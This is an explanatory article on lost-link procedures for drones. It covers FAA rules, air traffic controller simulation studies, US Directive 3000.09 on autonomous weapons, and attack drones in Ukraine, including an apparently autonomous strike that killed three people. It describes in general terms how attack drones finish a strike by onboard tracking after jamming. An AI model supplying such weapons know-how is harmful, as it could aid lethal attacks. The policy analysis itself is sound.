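The proposal's right-of-way rules do affect a drone that has lost its link. Ryan reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft that are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

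Suppose a crop duster without the broadcasting equipment meets a delivery drone over farmland. The crop duster's pilot would have to give way, but a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. While the link works, the drone's remote pilot might learn of the aircraft and turn the drone away. Once the link is lost, avoiding a collision depends on the crop duster's pilot and any sensors the drone carries. Near a heliport, the drone would have to give way, and avoiding a collision would depend on its sensors alone unless the other pilot spotted the drone.

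The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### One procedure for everyone, or one for each aircraft and place

Koschel argues that if every aircraft follows the single procedure in DO-400, everyone in the airspace can be confident of what a drone will do "without even having to know what type of aircraft it is." The FAA could also stop writing lengthy waivers for each type. The argument for a single procedure gets stronger as drones become more common. A controller who handles one military drone a week can learn its route, but one who handles 30 cargo drones from ten operators can't learn ten sets of rules and recall the right one within a minute.

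A common procedure would also be easier to practice. Controllers could train for it as they do for radio failure, and manufacturers could test their software against the same steps. In 2019, the UAS in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee wanted lost-link handling in the FAA's general orders partly for this reason. It saw the lack of standard procedures as a barrier to new types of operation.

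Supporters of tailored procedures point to places where the standard one works poorly. Sakakeeny and colleagues studied flights into Fort Worth Alliance, a cargo airport in Texas. For a drone arriving from Shreveport, to the southeast, the straight line to the initial approach fix crosses the whole Dallas–Fort Worth area and passes directly over its main airport. A controller could easily predict this route, but in simulations the drone came too close to about twice as many aircraft as it did on a detour around the area.

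Runways can cause similar trouble. Only one runway end at Alliance has a Category III landing system, and aircraft using it land toward the south. In a strong north wind, other traffic would land toward the north, so a lost-link drone that needed the system would have to land with a tailwind, head-on to that traffic. A local procedure could send the drone to a different airport on such days, provided the remote pilot updated the plan when the wind changed.

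Aircraft also differ in what they can do after losing link. The Predator B in 2006 could not land by itself, so a procedure ending in an automatic landing would not have worked for it. A slow aircraft with 20 hours of fuel can wait until the evening rush is over, but a battery-powered one may need to land within minutes.

The ICAO working paper accepted part of this argument. It offered a default procedure but acknowledged that crowded or complicated airspace might need a different one, and that controllers there might want more predictability than the default provided.

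Controllers have much less to learn when a lost-link procedure is specific to a location rather than to an aircraft. Controllers at Dallas already know the local airspace and would need to learn only one more route through it. Under the older authorizations, they would need to learn a different route for every operator and aircraft type. To make procedures location-specific, the 2019 committee suggested that the FAA and operators add lost-link information to the charts that pilots and controllers already use. Its report included sample charts for departure, arrival and approach.

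With charts like these, the standard could fix the decision time, the code, the initial period of predictable flight and the order of the steps, while the local chart supplied the route. The radio-failure rule works much like this. It is the same for every pilot, but the routes come from each flight's clearance and plan. Somebody would have to draw the charts, check them against traffic and terrain, and update them when a runway closes. That may not be worth the work for an airport that sees a few drones a year, where the default straight line would probably be good enough.

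Aircraft that can't follow the common steps would still need individual authorizations. A long-endurance survey drone without automatic landing, for example, could use the standard code and decision time, but its operator and the FAA would have to agree in advance on where it should circle and where it should come down.

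## Experiments on air traffic control and lost link

When transponder code 7400 appears on the screen, a controller has to notice it, find out where the aircraft will go, enter the new route in the air traffic computer and move other traffic out of the way. The aircraft keeps flying while the controller does this. Researchers have used simulations to estimate how long the work takes and which lost-link routes make it easier.

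### Noticing the code

Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, George Mason University students working for MITRE, wanted a way to compare lost-link procedures before anyone paid for a full experiment. Their *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2011) proposed measuring how predictable the aircraft is to the controller and how much work it causes.

For predictability, they used the time a controller takes to notice the aircraft's signal. Code 7400 was not yet in use, so they took reaction times from a MITRE experiment in which controllers had to spot the signal for a failed radio. They fitted a curve to those times. The share of controllers who have still not noticed after t seconds (for t above 3) is

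exp(−((t − 3) / 56.7)^1.14)

The average is 57 seconds, but some controllers take much longer:

| Time since the signal | Controllers who have not noticed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% |
| 1 minute | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 3% |
| 4 minutes | 0.6% |

The students simulated 200,000 link losses using a sample procedure in which the aircraft made its first maneuver after about three minutes. In 2.5 percent of the simulations, the aircraft maneuvered before the controller noticed the lost link.

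The students also estimated a 9.7 percent chance that two aircraft would come closer than the rules allow (a loss of separation) before the controller noticed. This figure is much weaker because it assumes that every lost link leads to a conflict, at a random moment between 2 and 5.5 minutes after the signal, and the slides give no data for that window. Even on those assumptions, combining the window with the curve gives only about 2 percent. The published figure is close to the share of controllers who have not noticed at two minutes, when a conflict first becomes possible, so the students may have counted all of those cases as losses of separation.

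To measure workload, they used a MITRE program that keeps simulated aircraft apart automatically, and counted the maneuvers it ordered. An unresponsive but predictable aircraft got the normal spacing of 5 nautical miles or 2,000 feet. An unpredictable one got 15 nautical miles or 4,000 feet, which is 18 times the volume of airspace. They expected more maneuvers as the aircraft became harder to predict, but the results were hard to interpret because the program moves many aircraft slightly to keep them all making progress, whereas a human controller would probably move as few as possible.

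### Two minutes to learn the route, four to prepare for it

The FAA later timed controllers directly. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020), ten working controllers from seven facilities handled simulated high-altitude traffic in the Oakland center's airspace. Nine of them had worked with uncrewed aircraft. Each worked without the assistant who often shares the job.

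Each controller did 14 half-hour runs, and a cargo drone lost its link in 13 of them. In one of those runs it simply continued on its flight plan. In the other 12 it eventually turned onto a new route made up of seven points and airways, at an unchanged altitude. The researchers varied three things:

- the delay between code 7400 and the controller learning the new route (one or four minutes);
- the time from then until the aircraft turned (two or four minutes);
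- the way the controller got the route: from the remote pilot by radio, on paper from a supervisor, or on the screen, where a click entered it in the computer.

The delivery method made the biggest difference. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How the route arrived | Average time to finish entering it | Workload from the lost link | Effectiveness of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot, by radio | 228 seconds | 5.8 | 5.0 |
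| Paper | 110 seconds | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Screen | 63 seconds | 3.5 | 8.8 |

Controllers who had to enter a route that the pilot gave by voice took almost four minutes on average. They finished nearly all entries within seven minutes, but the slowest took more than ten. When the aircraft turned after two minutes, it was often on its new route before the computer had the correct one, so neighboring controllers could not rely on their screens.

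In their abstract, Thompson and colleagues suggest that controllers should get the route within two minutes and that the aircraft should then make no turn for at least four minutes. At 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles a minute, an aircraft would fly up to 10 nautical miles before the controller knew its route and at least another 20 before it turned. Allowing seven minutes of preparation instead of four would increase the distance before the turn from 20 to 35 nautical miles.

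The evidence for the two-minute limit is weak, because the researchers tested delays of one and four minutes but not two. In their main text, they accept a delay of up to four minutes but note that controllers preferred a shorter one. Two minutes is a reasonable compromise, but the tests don't show that performance starts to suffer at that point.

The entry times support the four-minute minimum better than the controllers' ratings do. Controllers rated their own handling of the lost link as slightly safer with four minutes to prepare than with two (9.0 against 8.7), but they rated the operation as a whole as slightly less safe (8.4 against 8.7). In discussion they asked for more time, and some thought the simulated traffic had put them under less pressure than real traffic can.

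These minutes are added to the decision time, which the 2020 ICAO working paper proposed setting at four minutes in cruise. With the FAA's two and four minutes, the aircraft would first turn ten minutes after the failure, having flown 50 nautical miles at 300 knots. That is acceptable for an aircraft on an approved route across Nevada, but one on a temporary heading could end up far from where it was meant to be.

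The researchers had the aircraft turn at a named point on its route instead of after a fixed time. The controller can then enter the new route immediately, and the operator can check beforehand that the route avoids restricted airspace. In the experiment, they timed each link failure so that the aircraft reached the turning point at the right moment, but a real link might fail a mile before that point. To guarantee six minutes of warning at 300 knots, the aircraft would have to skip any turning point less than 30 nautical miles ahead, and the controller would have to know that it would skip it.

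### When the pilot reads out the route

Controllers generally wanted to learn the route as soon as possible, but when the pilot read it out by radio, they rated overall safety higher after a four-minute delay (8.5) than after a one-minute delay (6.9). Some said one minute had not given them enough time to prepare after they noticed the code. This fits the students' curve, on which more than a third of controllers would not have noticed the signal after a minute. However, the FAA's display had a blinking red 7400, which controllers may well notice faster than the older signal.

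Reading out a seven-part route also ties up the radio frequency. The controller has to write it down, read it back and type it in, and can make a mistake at each stage. As a result, controllers gave better ratings to the runs in which they had no radio contact with the pilot. This does not show that losing contact helps, because the researchers kept the radio working only in runs where the pilot had to dictate the route or the aircraft carried on as planned. They did not test what seems the best arrangement, in which the route appears on screen and the pilot is available for questions.

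### Lost-link routes on published charts

The pilot has much less to read out if the route is already on a chart. In a companion experiment, the FAA tried this in simulated airspace around Oakland and Hayward airports (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, *Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Technical Report*, 2019). Specialists added lost-link notes to existing departure, arrival and approach charts. For example, an aircraft that lost its link soon after take-off would fly to a point called ALTAM, cross to an arrival route and land back at Oakland. If the link failed after ALTAM, the aircraft would continue to its destination.

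Ten controllers took part in pairs, one handling arrivals and the other departures. None had worked with uncrewed aircraft. They went through six kinds of lost-link event, each once with a small jet and once with a turboprop, which made little difference. At the end they ranked the situations from easiest (1) to hardest (7):

| Situation | Average rank |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving aircraft continues as planned | 2.8 |
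| Departing aircraft returns to the airport | 3.5 |
| Departing aircraft circles once, then returns | 3.9 |
| Aircraft passing through diverts to Hayward | 5.2 |
| Two aircraft lose their links | 5.4 |
| Arriving aircraft lands against the traffic | 6.2 |

In the hardest case, the operator had filed an arrival for the landing direction the weather forecast suggested. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its traffic, but nobody could change the uncrewed aircraft's instructions. It flew toward the departure path, so controllers held departing aircraft on the ground. An average of 19.9 aircraft took off per run, compared with 26.8 when no link failed. Controllers rated the safety of these runs at 7.1, compared with 9.0 when a lost-link aircraft landed in the same direction as the other traffic.

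The researchers also wrote an instruction for tailwinds too strong for the aircraft, but did not test it. The tailwind in the simulation was light and within the aircraft's limits, so the aircraft landed safely, but it caused difficulties for everyone else.

The holding turn at ALTAM was meant to give controllers time to prepare for the aircraft's return. Five losses of separation occurred with the turn, none involving the lost-link aircraft. Eight occurred without it, three of which involved the lost-link aircraft. Yet controllers ranked the version with the turn as slightly harder. The numbers are too small for a statistical test. Thompson and colleagues recommend letting each airport choose, provided that every operator there uses the same procedure.

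All ten controllers considered published charts a workable way to communicate lost-link routes. However, they rarely looked at the charts because the remote pilots stayed in radio contact throughout and they could ask them instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the routes worked than that a controller could find the right one quickly. It also helps explain why pilots were useful here but a burden in the high-altitude experiment, because confirming a published route takes one short exchange while dictating a new one takes several.

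### Across Dallas or around it

NASA's study of flights into Fort Worth Alliance used no controllers, which allowed the researchers to try many more flights. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 flights of a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop, with eleven flights spaced ten minutes apart on each of nine routes. For the surrounding traffic, they replayed the tracks of about 4,700 real flights from the morning of 18 January 2022.

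For each flight, the researchers counted how many other aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and 5 nautical miles horizontally. They compared the planned route with the lost-link route, which went straight to the start of the approach:

| Flight from | Planned route (median aircraft) | Lost-link route (median aircraft) |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 4 | 4 |
| Austin | 6 | 4 |
| Little Rock | 6 | 4 |
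| Shreveport, across Dallas | 7 | 8 |
| Shreveport, around Dallas | – | 4 |

Because the recorded aircraft could not react, each number is roughly a count of the aircraft that somebody would have had to move, not a count of near-collisions. The counts for the planned routes are also well above zero, because no controller was separating those flights either.

The straight line from Shreveport affected only one more aircraft than the planned route, which also passes through the busy area. The detour did better because it kept the aircraft almost entirely out of that area. The aircraft spent 400 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the main airport on the detour, compared with 1,750 on the straight line. An operator could get much of the same benefit by planning the whole flight around Dallas, but every trip would then take more time and fuel.

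From the other three directions, where the straight line avoids the worst traffic, the standard procedure did as well as the detour. This supports using a common default with local exceptions where needed. The result depends somewhat on the separation limit used. With a limit of 3 nautical miles, which controllers can use closer to airports, the lost-link route from Austin affected three aircraft and the planned route affected two.

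All the flights took place on one morning with little bad weather, and the count for a single route could vary from zero to eight depending on departure time. Sakakeeny and colleagues therefore want measures that include the complexity of the surrounding traffic, followed by simulations with people. A simple count does not reflect that a controller can turn three aircraft in a line with less effort than two converging from different directions.

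### NASA's nine requirements for small drones

Operators of small drones at low altitude usually have no air traffic controller to warn when they lose the link. In the traffic system NASA has been developing for these drones, operators file plans with a service supplier, a company whose software shares the plans and checks them for conflicts. Jung and Nag, in *Automated Management of Small Unmanned Aircraft System Communications and Navigation Contingency*, describe a 2019 demonstration of nine requirements for this system. Operators made 352 flights over Reno, Nevada, and Corpus Christi, Texas, some with scripted failures and some with real ones.

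| Requirement | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a lost link and degraded navigation | 2 | Met |
| Define a response to each | 2 | Met |
| Collect data on abnormal events | 1 | Met |
| Share those responses with the service supplier | 2 | Partly met |
| Tell the supplier how the drone detects each failure | 2 | Not met |

The drones' built-in functions responded as required. A typical drone flew back to its launch point after five seconds without contact, or landed if it detected fewer than six navigation satellites. Informing others was the problem, because operators had to store contingency plans with their supplier, but only 33 of the 116 reported events activated one. The 116 events included problems other than lost links, so these figures don't give the failure rate for lost links alone.

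This was partly because an operator reported a failure to the flight director, who worked out what had happened and then told the supplier. Controllers in the FAA's high-altitude experiment had a similar problem with routes given by voice. Jung and Nag propose that the operator and supplier agree on exactly what counts as a lost link, so that the supplier's software can detect it and activate the plan without waiting for a call.

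They also propose separate timers for the two directions of the link. In the demonstration, the drone was to make a safe landing after 30 seconds without status data reaching the operator, or after 300 seconds without commands reaching the drone. If both directions failed together, the shorter limit would presumably apply. A drone flying home at 15 meters per second would then cover only 450 meters before it had to land, so it could not return from farther away. Operators would need to account for that case when setting the two limits.

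One proposal, unlike DO-400, would have the drone resume its operation automatically when the link returns. This could work if the supplier's software updates everyone simultaneously, but with an intermittent link the plan could change every few seconds, and the demonstration's reporting was far too slow to keep up.

### Rare and combined failures

The FAA and George Mason teams all assumed that only the link had failed. In their experiments, the aircraft sent the right code, flew the right route and, in the Oakland airport runs, landed itself. At Nogales, however, the transponder was off, the engine had stopped and the stored route was not the one in the authorization. The Fire Scout sent its lost-link signal and then flew the wrong way. A controller trained only on aircraft that follow their lost-link procedures might take longer to realize that one was not doing so.

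Jung and Nag address one combination, a lost link with degraded navigation. Their proposed software handles the navigation problem first, because a drone needs to know its position to fly home. The supplier can't detect a navigation failure once the link is down, so they recommend that the contingency plan for a lost link also cover navigation failure. They made this recommendation after the demonstration, and the flights didn't test it.

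The participants were also unusually well prepared. Before each high-altitude run, the FAA gave controllers a sheet explaining the timings and how the route would arrive, and almost every run included a lost link. One controller still never entered a route because he did not see the small marker on his screen. A controller who sees code 7400 twice a year, at the end of a long shift, would probably do worse.

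More runs would help with studying common problems. For instance, Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers' Performance*, used shorter and longer time limits to vary how often controllers had to deal with a declared lost link. Rare events require far more runs. In roughly 130 lost-link runs at high altitude, no lost-link aircraft lost separation. If the true risk were one in 44 per run, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no losses of separation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 15,000 hours at half an hour per run.

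A computer can easily run 30,000 simulations, but someone has to program the failures and decide how often they occur together. Those rates have to come from operating records, which rarely include flights that lost their link and landed safely. Simulators are more useful for finding out how people respond to a rare failure. For example, the FAA could have a simulated aircraft transmit the lost-link transponder code, 7400, then leave its published route, and measure how long controllers take to notice. Ten controllers would be enough to learn something, even if nobody knows how often this would happen in service.

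## Armed aircraft out of contact: US Directive 3000.09 and the war in Ukraine

If an armed drone loses its link during an attack, its lost-link response has to determine whether the attack continues as well as where the aircraft goes. The operator can no longer call off the attack, and the jammer that broke the link may well belong to the force under attack. The US Defense Department wrote a rule for this situation in 2012 and dropped the wording in 2023. In Ukraine, both armies have fielded drones that can finish an attack without a link, and Russia has reportedly flown some with no link at all.

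### The lost-communications rule

Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies them by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets with no further human action. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may track them, time when to fire and steer itself to them.

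The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), prohibited semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking a target that an authorized operator hadn't already selected "in the event of degraded or lost communications." This rule did not require the weapon to abort, so it could continue toward a target that an operator had selected before the link failed.

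This condition applied only to the ordinary approval process. A military service could still request a drone that would find new targets after losing its link, but three senior officials had to approve it before development and again before it entered service, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived their review because of an urgent need.

The sentence is missing from the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Several other passages changed in ways that affect a drone out of contact:

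| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those that obey the rule above | Those with no mode intended to work autonomously |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| If the weapon cannot stay within those limits | Stop, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
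| "Specific target group" | Not defined | One particular formation or flotilla, for example; a type of tank does not count |

In most cases, both versions of the directive lead to the same result. A drone designed to start selecting targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under either version. The drafters may have thought the old sentence redundant.

The two versions treat malfunctions differently. Suppose a software fault makes a drone's tracker jump from the chosen vehicle to the one beside it. That design would have violated the 2012 sentence but not the 2023 rule, because the drone still has no *intended* autonomous mode. The newer text covers the fault only through its general requirements to test weapons and minimize failures. It lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and says that minimizing failures does not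 mean "never engaging targets."

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes the directive stricter for a drone without a link. The drone can send a request for input but cannot receive a reply, so under the 2023 wording it has to stop the attack. This applies only when the drone cannot complete the attack within the limits its operator intended, so a lost link alone does not trigger the requirement.

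The deletion seems to have attracted little attention. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions clause by clause and objected to the removal of the word "control" from several passages, but did not discuss the lost-communications sentence. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, had described the directive's "fundamental approach" as sound.

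Both versions of the directive exclude munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. The directive may therefore not cover a small attack drone that a pilot steers by video all the way to impact. It would apply if the drone also had a computer that finishes the attack after the link fails.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a third version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new text seems to have been public by early December. The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but it calls for AI systems that are "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Nobody can do either with a drone that has lost its link, so a literal reading would make continuing an attack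 harder to justify. However, the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the military's use of AI, and its drafters probably did not intend that reading.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

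The new drafters must also deal with weapons whose category depends on a setting. Some can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone," according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A crew that leaves such a weapon in the wrong mode can't correct the mistake after the link fails.

### A bunker, a truck and a bridge

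The sentence in the 2012 directive is still the clearest statement of the difference between continuing an attack on a target that a person选selected and selecting a new target after losing contact. Three hypothetical attacks show how well this distinction works.

An operator picks an ammunition bunker from a photograph and sends a drone toward it at 25 meters per second. The link fails 3 kilometers short, two minutes before impact. A person chose the bunker and it cannot move, so the drone may continue under either version of the directive. It still has to find the bunker, which could be difficult if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well. If friendly troops capture the bunker after the link fails, nobody can call off the strike. That is unlikely to happen in two minutes, but much more likely if the link fails an hour from the target.

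An operator might mark a military truck on the drone's video, then lose the link before the truck turns onto another road. The operator selected the truck rather than its location, so a drone that follows it is still attacking the same target.

Suppose a drone is following a truck that disappears behind a warehouse for ten seconds. At 15 meters per second, the truck could reappear anywhere within 150 meters, an area of about seven hectares that may contain other trucks. Software that picks the truck most like its stored image may pick the wrong one. If it does, the drone has selected a new target, even though its designers programmed it to keep the original one.

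The directive doesn't specify how certain the match has to be. It accepts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. A cautious designer could have the drone break off the attack if it loses sight of the truck for more than a second or two, or whenever it detects two possible matches. If the operator had selected the whole convoy, any truck in it would be a permitted target. An instruction to attack any truck of that model would not qualify, because the 2023 text excludes types of target.

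In the third attack, the operator selects a bridge that carries military supplies, at a time when no civilians are near it. After the link fails, a bus stops on the bridge. The 2012 sentence still lets the drone continue, because the bridge is the target a person selected. The sentence guards against an attack on the wrong object, but not against an attack on the selected object after civilians arrive.

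Other parts of the directive help only if the drone can recognize the bus. If the operator's limits include "no civilians on the bridge" and the drone can check that, it has to stop, because it cannot get new input. A drone that can't tell a bus from a tank will not detect that it has gone outside its limits. The 2023 text requires senior reviewers to check that a design accounts for "risks to non-targets," but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, though they still need a legal review.

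Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A crew that has lost its link to the aircraft cannot see new danger to civilians. Article 57 could be read as excusing that crew, or as requiring it to have considered such danger before launch and stored an instruction for it. The second reading seems better, since otherwise an attacker could escape the duty by using a worse radio.

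### Why attack drones in Ukraine keep going

Pilots fly most small attack drones by video. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because trees and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and because armies put their jammers close to whatever they want to protect.

Return-to-home, the usual default on a camera drone, is a poor response to jamming for a one-way attack drone, which may not carry enough battery to get back. If it does, it brings a live warhead toward its own crew. Leaving the jammed area could restore the link, but on a second approach the drone would meet the same jammer.

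Hovering keeps the drone inside the jammed area until the battery runs down. Landing leaves live explosives in a field or in enemy hands.

Continuing in a straight line after losing the link works only against a large, stationary target. Suppose a jammer cuts the link when the drone is 300 meters from its target and flying at 25 meters per second, which leaves 12 seconds of flight. A heading error of two degrees makes it miss by about 10 meters, and a truck moving at 10 meters per second will have traveled 120 meters. To hit a small or moving target, the drone therefore needs to track it and correct its own course.

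With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. A small computer on the drone stores the target's appearance, searches each new frame for the best match near the target's last position, and steers to keep the drone on a collision course. The pilot can watch and cancel while the link works. If the link fails, the computer continues the same loop, since none of its steps uses the radio. The drone needs no link timeout or separate lost-link mode, so there is no delay in its response for the enemy to exploit.

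The designer still has to decide what happens if the match is lost. The drone can dive at the last known position, break off, or search for something similar. If it searches, it may attack a target that no person has selected.

By January 2026, both sides on Ukraine's 800-mile front were using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Some pilots avoid jamming by controlling the drone through an optical fiber that it unwinds as it flies, but the fiber can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

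Russia has gone further with the V2U, an attack drone that matches its camera's view against stored pictures of the terrain to navigate when satellite signals are jammed. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the radio equipment an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS also reports that V2Us have selected targets independently. On some test flights, however, a person picked the objective and the software handled only the final approach, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). The directive distinguishes weapons that select their own targets from those that attack only targets a person has selected, and the V2U can be either, depending on how its crew prepares the flight.

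### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometers from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

According to Ukrainian air defense commanders and the team that examined the wreckage, Russian operators had sent the drone to the gas station, and its software chose the exact target once it was close. The target was most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated beside people who were sheltering there.

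The drone apparently had no link, so this was not a lost-link response. It was out of contact from the start of its flight, a condition other drones reach only when something fails. No operator could have stopped it after launch, however good the reception.

Although the evidence for some parts of this account is weaker, the deaths are not in doubt and the absence of a pilot is fairly well supported. Investigators found no radio antennas in the wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city, and none of the roughly half a dozen drones in the wave was transmitting. An explosion can destroy an antenna, but it can't have caused the lack of transmissions beforehand. Three days before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defense minister, had reported another Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer.

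A drone without a radio could be flying to stored coordinates. Such a drone could still use the Nvidia Jetson Orin computer that investigators found, since the V2U uses the same module to navigate by camera, though DroneXL argues that it would have no use for one. The software is better evidence. The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the stored terrain images and the code that determined which objects the drone would attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the code was readable.

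Establishing what the drone did requires a record of its flight, because the code shows only what it could do. The crash site doesn't help identify the target, because the drone hit a wall before it reached anything it might have been aiming at. It is therefore fair to call the propane tanks the "most likely" target.

All of this comes from one side in the war, mostly through one article. Kramer (2026) reported the strike for The New York Times. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), The Insider and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeat his findings, so they add no independent confirmation. Semafor calls these the first deaths that experts believe Russia has inflicted with no person "in the loop." An earlier case could easily have gone unnoticed, because identifying one requires wreckage with a readable computer.

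Whether the drone "chose its own target" also depends on what its operators selected. If they selected only a type of object, by sending it to look for propane tanks in the area, the drone chose the target. If they picked the tanks at that particular gas station, those tanks could count as a specific target group under the US definition, and the software only steered toward one of them. The Insider's account, in which operators directed the drone to a specific station, is compatible with the second reading. The directive doesn't bind Russia, but under its definition the headline's accuracy depends on a detail that only the operators know.

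Neither reading makes the attack more acceptable, because people chose to attack a gas station, which is normally a civilian object. Acting mayor Regina Kharchenko told CNN that Russia had made 54 drone strikes on the city's gas stations in just over three weeks, up to 27 July, and that four people had died. Those figures include all drones, most of which may have had pilots. Local air defense officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on gas stations and military recruitment offices, but they didn't know why.

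The immediate cause of the deaths was poor flying. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or seen the people beside it and turned away. A rule against selecting new targets would not have prevented them, because the drone never reached a target.

### Continue or abort

Supporters of continuing the mission after losing contact say that the human decision comes before launch. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defense publication, argues that the phrase "in the loop" implies constant human supervision, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. An artillery shell, for example, can't be recalled once it is fired. On this view, commanders are responsible for authorizing the weapon against a particular target in particular conditions, and a later loss of contact doesn't undo their judgment. The article adds that the United States has to prepare to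 fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

Making every drone abort when it loses its link also has a tactical drawback, because a jammer then protects whatever is near it. The enemy only has to transmit noise on the right frequency, without shooting the drone down or deceiving its navigation. The US government has also argued, in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can be more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. This is plausible in the last 12 seconds of an attack, when the alternative is an unguided live warhead.

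Human Rights Watch holds that control includes "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to keep a weapon from causing harm, so a decision made in advance is not enough. It wants a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon rejects "never engaging targets" as a way to reduce risk, but Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right result when a weapon operates without such control.

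That position clearly forbids a drone that has lost its link from searching for new targets. It is less clear about a drone already tracking a truck its pilot chose, since a person selected the target but can no longer stop the attack. Those who favor aborting can point to the bus on the bridge. The pilot made the decision when the bridge was empty, and the situation has since changed. They also doubt that internal policy will hold under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cited the Pentagon's refusal to accept the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products in fully autonomous weapons as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

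Much of the disagreement is about how long a human's judgment about a target remains valid. Suppose civilians arrive at a target at random, on average once an hour. The chance that someone arrives within 12 seconds of the link failing is about 0.3 percent, and within 20 minutes it is about 28 percent. An artillery shell is a fair comparison for a drone that strikes 12 seconds after losing its link, but a poor one for a drone that strikes after 20 minutes, because few shells stay in the air for more than a couple of minutes. A time limit stored on the drone would let it finish an attack that was nearly over and make it abort one that had barely begun. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area would allow such a rule, but the directive doesn't specify a duration.

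An abort also needs a stored plan, because the drone still carries its explosive and will come down somewhere. The designer has to give it a way to make the fuse safe, and the crew has to choose a crash site before each flight. In a city there may be no suitable site within reach, and a drone that breaks off an attack on a military truck could crash into a home.

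## Aircraft that choose their own response

People set a NATO contingency waypoint, a return-to-home option or a time limit on an attack before the link fails. An aircraft with enough sensors and computing power can make some of these choices itself, in flight. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a scale of autonomy. A radio-controlled drone is at level 0, and one that flies a stored mission is at level 1. Most lost-link responses in standards and autopilots are at level 2, where the aircraft switches between stored plans according to its situation. At levels 3 to 5 the aircraft handles faults and contingencies on its own, and the higher levels add cooperation among several aircraft.

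Another scale in the survey, Tom Sheridan's, ranks systems by how much the operator still does. At one level the computer acts only after the operator approves, and at the next the operator has a limited time to veto the action. Both levels assume a working link. If the link fails, an aircraft that needs approval can do nothing new, while one that allows a veto does whatever its computer proposes, because no veto can arrive. A veto added for safety may therefore leave the aircraft unconstrained during a lost link.

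### Rules for a drone over a city

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, worked out a set of responses for a 7-kilogram drone that would carry defibrillators across a city at a height of about 120 meters:

1. If an outside service is temporarily unavailable, the drone hovers.
2. If communication is permanently lost, or a fault on board still lets it navigate, it returns to base.
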